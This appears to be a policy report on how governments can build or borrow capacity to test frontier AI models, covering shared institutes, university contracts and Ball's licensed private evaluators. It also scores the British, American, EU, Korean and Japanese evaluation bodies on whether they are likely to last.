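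Sharing results is harder than sharing software. The same model can look safe on one test and dangerous on another, so a government that receives a result needs to know the test conditions. Researchers for the World Internet Conference recommend starting with common methods and joint tests, and accepting each other's results only later. Members of the network have run joint tests, including one of AI agents in 2025. But the most useful results are often secret, because a developer shared them in confidence or because they draw on intelligence. A member can receive those only if it has staff with security clearances and secure storage.

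A government that relies on another country's institute is also exposed to that institute's problems. When the White House interfered with the British institute's access to new American models in September 2026, any government that relied on British results would have lost them too, with no say in the negotiations.

To use the network well, a state needs at least a few people who can rerun a published test, notice what it leaves out and explain the result to a minister. The state could ask for a place in joint tests in exchange for something the larger members lack, which for Kenya or India could be tests in local languages.

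### Sharing an institute with neighbours

Several countries could jointly fund one institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes such an institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study regional risks, and work with scholars and officials in many countries.

A shared institute could cost each country very little. If all 55 members of the African Union split an annual budget of $7 million equally, each would pay about $127,000. If only ten paid, each would owe $700,000. The institute might also bring some African researchers home by offering a salary and a group of colleagues that no single ministry could easily match.

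The hard part is getting the governments to agree. They would have to choose a location, a director and a formula for payments, and a member that stopped paying could still read the published results. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but it is not binding. Even the EU, which has legal institutions that Africa lacks, struggles to hire quickly for its AI Office while balancing 27 nationalities.

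The proposed institute would help African users by testing local models, but those tests would not show their governments what the strongest American and Chinese models can do. To test closed models before release, the institute would need agreements with developers, who might prefer one request from a continent to dozens from separate governments. It could start with open-weight models, which it could test without permission.

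Each member would still need someone at home to receive the findings. If a regional institute warned that a model made phone fraud much easier, it could not order a bank in Nairobi to change its security checks. A Kenyan regulator would have to understand the warning and act on it.

### Commissioning universities

A government can buy research without employing the researchers, as India does by funding its cells through grants. This gives the government quick access to equipment and staff, and professors who would never join a ministry can take part.

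A government that funds a laboratory through an ordinary grant has no right to demand an urgent test. A better contract would pay the laboratory to keep a small team available and to begin a test within, say, a week of a request. It would also settle in advance who may publish the results and how the laboratory must protect an unreleased model. The government would still need someone to write the request. An instruction such as "Test whether this model is dangerous" is too vague, because the laboratory has to know which danger to test for, what kind of attacker to assume and how many attempts to allow.

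Partners can also have conflicts of interest. India's call was open to companies and start-ups as well as universities, so a cell could be testing a model from a firm that supplies or funds its parent organisation. The centre can prevent this only if it knows the field well enough to spot the connection.

### Licensed private evaluators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written for the United States, contains the most developed argument for relying on private bodies. Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a public commission to license private organisations, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly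 negligent.

Developers would have an obvious reason to pick the most lenient organisation. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of an organisation that behaved negligently, and every developer certified by that organisation would then lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid an organisation that certified careless ones.

A common argument for such plans is that governments can't hire the experts. Ball accepts that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may make hiring harder for governments, but he leaves it off his list of uniquely governmental problems because the British and American institutes had found able staff. He gives three other reasons to doubt a government regulator: agencies are slow to adopt new technology, legislatures underfund them, and companies may not trust them with commercial secrets.

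The record since then supports him on funding in the United States, where the centre's budget stayed small despite support from both parties. Britain has funded its institute far better, so underfunding is a political choice. Britain's experience also weakens his point about technology, because other evaluators have adopted the testing tools that its civil servants wrote.

Ball's concern about trust applies mainly to regulators, and much less to a public body that only tests models. Companies do share unreleased models with the British institute, which can't fine them. Ball's example of a trusted intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of the companies themselves, so outsiders might trust it less than its members do.

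The main objection to his plan is that a state has to know enough to judge what it buys. The plan itself supports this objection, because the commission would have to assess whether each applicant was technically capable, audit it regularly, and investigate whether it had ignored a developer's failures. If an evaluator certified a model after a test so easy that every model passed, the paperwork would be in order, and only someone who knew how to write a harder test would see the problem. Ball would put the director of NIST or of the American institute on the commission, so he assumes that the state already has people with this expertise.

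Ball's penalty may also be hard to use. There are only about five leading developers, so revoking one licence could strip two or three of them of protection at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that over anything short of a disaster. The private organisations would also face the familiar conflicts of interest, because they would recruit from the same companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting the proportion who come from industry.

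Protection from lawsuits is an even weaker incentive for companies to seek certification in countries without a leading developer, because an American company probably worries little about damages in a Kenyan court. Such a country could accept certificates from organisations licensed by another government, but it would then depend on that government's commission. It could also require a certificate for any AI sold to the public sector, which would give it some influence over companies that want its business.

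All of these alternatives need fewer public employees than an institute does, but each needs some. A team of five might be enough to begin with: two people who can run and modify tests, one specialist each in cyber and biological risks, and one person to manage contracts and secure information. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per person in Washington, the team would cost $1.75 million a year, and considerably less in Delhi or Nairobi. It could not test every new model, but it could repeat a sample of the tests that others had run and tell a minister when a reassuring certificate was based on a bad test.

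## Judging whether a body will last

A government that relies on another country's AI tests needs to know whether the body that runs them is likely to last, and so do the legislators who fund that body. Seven indicators can give a reasonable idea, and an outsider can check most of them without special access.

### The indicators and how to apply them

The table gives thresholds for a strong and a weak score on each indicator, and anything in between counts as mixed. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but scorers should set them before looking at any particular body, because they may otherwise be generous to institutions they like.

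| Indicator | What to ask for | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | How many people write or run tests, and how many of last year's staff remain | At least 50, and not falling | Fewer than 10 |
| Secure money | The sum already committed for next year, divided by this year's budget | 80% or more | 20% or less |
| Legal basis | The text of any act | A law requires somebody to do the body's work | No law establishes the body or gives it tasks |
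| Leadership | The dates of every head, including acting ones | A permanent head now, and under three months without one in the past two years | No permanent head now |
| Freedom to publish | Test results on named models in the past year | Results on leading models, including some that embarrassed a developer | No test results |
| Access to new models | Which models developers shared before release | Most leading developers shared theirs, with no interruption in the past year | None did |
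| Support across parties | Votes, manifestos and ministers' statements | Rival parties have each voted for the body, funded it or kept it | A party likely to govern wants to close it |

Asking for a number or a date works best, because ministers can answer general questions with general statements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) wrote that the British institute worked with "the national security community and government experts", but gave no number of staff, tests or models. A better question would be how many technical staff the institute had a year ago and how many of them are still there. If the answer were 60 out of 90, a third would have left within the year, and at that rate the average stay would be about two and a half years.

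Press figures need similar care. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The institute's advert a month later listed about 200 staff, so The Star's figure probably covered only technical staff. The £360 million has no stated period and probably covers several years.

The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star. An auditor with security clearance could therefore check more than a journalist can. The auditor could compare the list of all tests with the list of published ones to see whether results that embarrassed a developer were more likely to stay private.

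If the evidence for a score is missing, the scorer should leave the score blank instead of entering "weak". The scorer also shouldn't add the scores into a total, because a body with plenty of money but no testers could get a respectable total even though it can't do its job.

### Five bodies in December 2026

| Indicator | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office | South Korean institute | Japanese institute |
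|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Strong: over 100, up from about 90 | Mixed: fewer than about 67 staff in total, and some have left | Mixed: over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical | | |
| Secure money | Strong: a settlement for three or four years, since increased | Weak: Congress votes each year | | | |
| Legal basis | Weak: none | Weak: only NIST's general duties | Strong: the AI Act gives the Commission duties that somebody must carry out | Mixed: the minister may run an institute but need not | Weak: the AI law does not establish it |
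| Leadership | Mixed: a permanent director since August, after an interim one | Weak: an acting head since July | | | |
| Freedom to publish | Strong: unflattering results on Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Mixed: results on Chinese models only | | | |
| Access to new models | Mixed: early access, with an interruption in September | Strong: agreements with five developers | Mixed: a right to demand access, but not before release | | |
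| Support across parties | Strong: Conservatives founded it and Labour kept it | Strong: both parties in Congress have funded it | Strong: the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 | Strong: a nearly unanimous vote for the law that lists its tasks | Mixed: one party has led every government since it opened |

Thirteen of the 35 cells are blank, ten of them for South Korea and Japan. Both countries put their institutes inside much larger organisations, so the host's budget and headcount are a poor guide to the institute's own. A legislator could probably fill most of the blanks with one set of written questions.

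Some of the scores are debatable. A stricter scorer could rate the American centre weak on publishing, because it was reportedly ordered to pause its reports. Its strong score for access depends on agreements whose current status is unclear.

Britain's score for access is mixed because its access varied sharply over the year. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. When the White House relented in October, a reporter asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) quotes his answer that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any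 outcome".

A scorer should ask what developers share as well as when they share it. The Star reported that the British institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The researchers can therefore measure what a model does but may struggle to explain why, or to predict what the next model will do.

Cross-party support in Britain looks solid. In the Lords in January 2026, a peer praised Rishi Sunak's institute for checking new technology "without stunting innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the model Anthropic had withheld, Burnham invited "colleagues on all sides of the House" to join the discussion about AI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

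### Would the scores have given any warning?

One way to test the procedure is to apply it to the American centre as it stood in December 2024, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Its first director had been in charge for most of the year, and it had just published tests of American models. It would have scored strong or nearly so on leadership and publishing, and weak on money and legal basis. Two years later, money and legal basis were no worse, but leadership had fallen to weak and publishing to mixed.

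A scorer should therefore ask who could reverse each strong score, and how quickly. In Britain, the chancellor could cut the institute's money at the next Budget, and the prime minister could within a day stop it from publishing. Access can disappear just as fast, even by a foreign government's decision. The technical staff would take longer to lose, perhaps a year or two, but also much longer to replace. In the American case, the weak legal basis was a warning because no law required the administration to let the centre publish.

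Scoring a body every six months would also help, since a trend is easier to interpret than a single score. The scorer could add a forecast, such as the probability that in two years the body will still be testing new models before release. A sensible starting point is the yearly closure rate of 3% to 7% for other public bodies, plus some extra risk that the body stays open but loses its function.

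### Seven explanations and the cases against them

The EU AI Office has the strongest statutory basis of the five bodies and the British institute one of the weakest, yet the British institute has far more testers, and at least two people left the EU office to join it. A statute is therefore not what matters most. A president's backing can also give a body authority for a while without a law. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it has agreed deadlines with six of the largest companies. A statute may still protect a body from closure, but we can't tell from these five, because none of them has closed.

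A body's budget is a better guide to what it can do than to whether it will survive. The British institute has the most money and the most technical staff. But the American centre survived a hostile party taking power on about $10 million a year, and Canada's institute survived a change of leader on about $7 million. Money is also partly a result of success. In April 2026, after the British institute tested Mythos Preview, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The extra £120 million came six months later.

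General state capacity hardly varies among the five, since they all belong to rich governments with able officials. It also doesn't predict which governments build an institute, as Germany and India show.

Having the leading developers nearby does not guarantee a country the best evaluation body. The United States is home to nearly all of them, and its centre has good access to models. But their presence also drew the centre into the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which seems to be why it lost a director in April 2026. The companies' location matters more for Britain, which depends on models that another government can withhold. In July, a cross-party committee of MPs said American restrictions had shown that even allies could cut Britain off, according to the legal news service MLex.

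Closeness to the head of government had opposite effects in the two countries. In Britain it gave the institute an audience. In the United States, the White House's growing involvement in the centre coincided with the order to pause its reports. Even in Britain, the institute's success does not seem to have begun with closeness. The institute grew mostly inside the science ministry, although one of the institute's leaders advised Keir Starmer for part of that time. Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, shortly before Burnham took office, that AI was not a priority for him, but events then gave him a reason to listen to an institute that had already shown what it could do.

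Usefulness to security agencies fits the American record fairly well as a sign that a body will last, since the Trump administration kept the work those agencies value and restricted the public reports. But agencies that value a skill may decide to acquire it themselves, and Trump's June order gave the NSA work much like the centre's.

The same could happen in Britain on a smaller scale. In October, HM Treasury announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Both will probably compete with the institute for cyber specialists, though neither is meant to test new models. Demand for these specialists is growing. In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

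Support from rival parties is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because no body that clearly had it has closed. South Korea's institute survived the impeachment of one president and the election of his opponent. But Japan's institute has also survived, and only one party has led the government since it opened. And support from both parties in Congress did not protect the American centre's director or its reports. At best, cross-party support explains why a body continues to exist and receive funding, but it doesn't account for much of what makes the body useful.

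### The closest pair

Britain and the United States make the best comparison. Both announced their AI bodies in November 2023 without a statute, relied on voluntary agreements with the same companies, and saw a rival party take power within fifteen months. Both dropped "safety" from the body's name in 2025. Yet by December 2026, the British institute had a permanent director and was publishing tests of American models. The American centre had an acting head and had last published a test of an American model two years earlier.

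It would be convenient to attribute the gap to one cause, but the two differ in many other ways.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | A taskforce announced seven months earlier | None |
| Incoming party | Had promised to keep the institute | Had promised to repeal the president's order on AI |
| Money | About $80 million a year, settled for several years | About $10 million, voted each year |
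| Who can apply for technical jobs | People of almost any nationality | US citizens |
| Original host | A ministry for science and technology | A standards agency inside the Commerce Department |
| Leading developers | Mostly foreign | Mostly domestic |
| Other agencies with a role in testing models | Partners of the institute | Partners, but also possible replacements |

The incoming party's attitude is probably the most important of these for leadership and publishing. Between December 2024 and December 2026, the American centre's budget stayed at about $10 million, NIST still hosted it, it still had no statute, and the leading developers were still American. Since none of these changed, none could have caused the centre's decline by itself. The government did change, and with it the White House's interest in the centre.

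Even this comparison is imperfect. Models became much better at hacking during those two years, so a different president might also have wanted more secrecy. A factor that stayed the same can also start to matter when something else changes. The lack of a statute did no visible harm under Joe Biden, but it made the centre easier to silence under Trump.

### Why five young bodies can't settle the question

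Suppose that money and cross-party support each improve a body's performance by some unknown amount, and that one country has both and another has neither. If the first country's body scores two points higher, the two effects must add up to two, but money could account for all, half or none of that difference. To separate the effects, we would need a body with one and not the other, since adding more bodies with both or neither would still show only the combined effect.

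Seven explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and five bodies can cover at most five of those combinations. The five cases can show that a cause isn't always necessary, as the British institute does for a statute, but they can't measure how much each cause contributes.

A writer who looks for explanations after seeing the results can also easily find one that fits by chance. Suppose seven factors have no effect on how well a body does, and separate coin tosses decide whether each one is present in Britain and in the United States. Each factor has a one in four chance of being present in Britain and absent in the United States, which would make it look like a cause of British success. The chance that at least one of the seven fits this way is 87% (1 − 0.75⁷).

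The five bodies are not independent cases either, because governments have borrowed from one another's designs. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* calls such institutes "the first global institutional model for AI governance". According to The Star, Jade Leung of the British institute travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own body the next year. Several institutes might therefore succeed or fail together for reasons largely unrelated to how each government set up its own.

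Closure is especially hard to study because the five bodies are so young. They have existed for about 14 years combined. If each had a 5% chance of closing each year, there would be a roughly even chance that all five would still be open (0.95¹⁴ = 49%). Their survival so far is therefore what we would expect from ordinary government bodies.

Some of the explanations should soon become easier to separate. If Congress raises the American centre's budget to $27 million and the White House still restricts its reports, the centre's funding and its freedom to publish will diverge for the first time. If the centre then fills its 34 new posts and keeps the people it hires, the budget would look more important than it does now. The EU AI Office plans to recruit about 40 people during 2027, which will show whether a body with strong legal powers can catch up on staff. The importance of support from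 rival parties may take longer to test. One test would be a victory for Reform UK, which had no part in founding the British institute.
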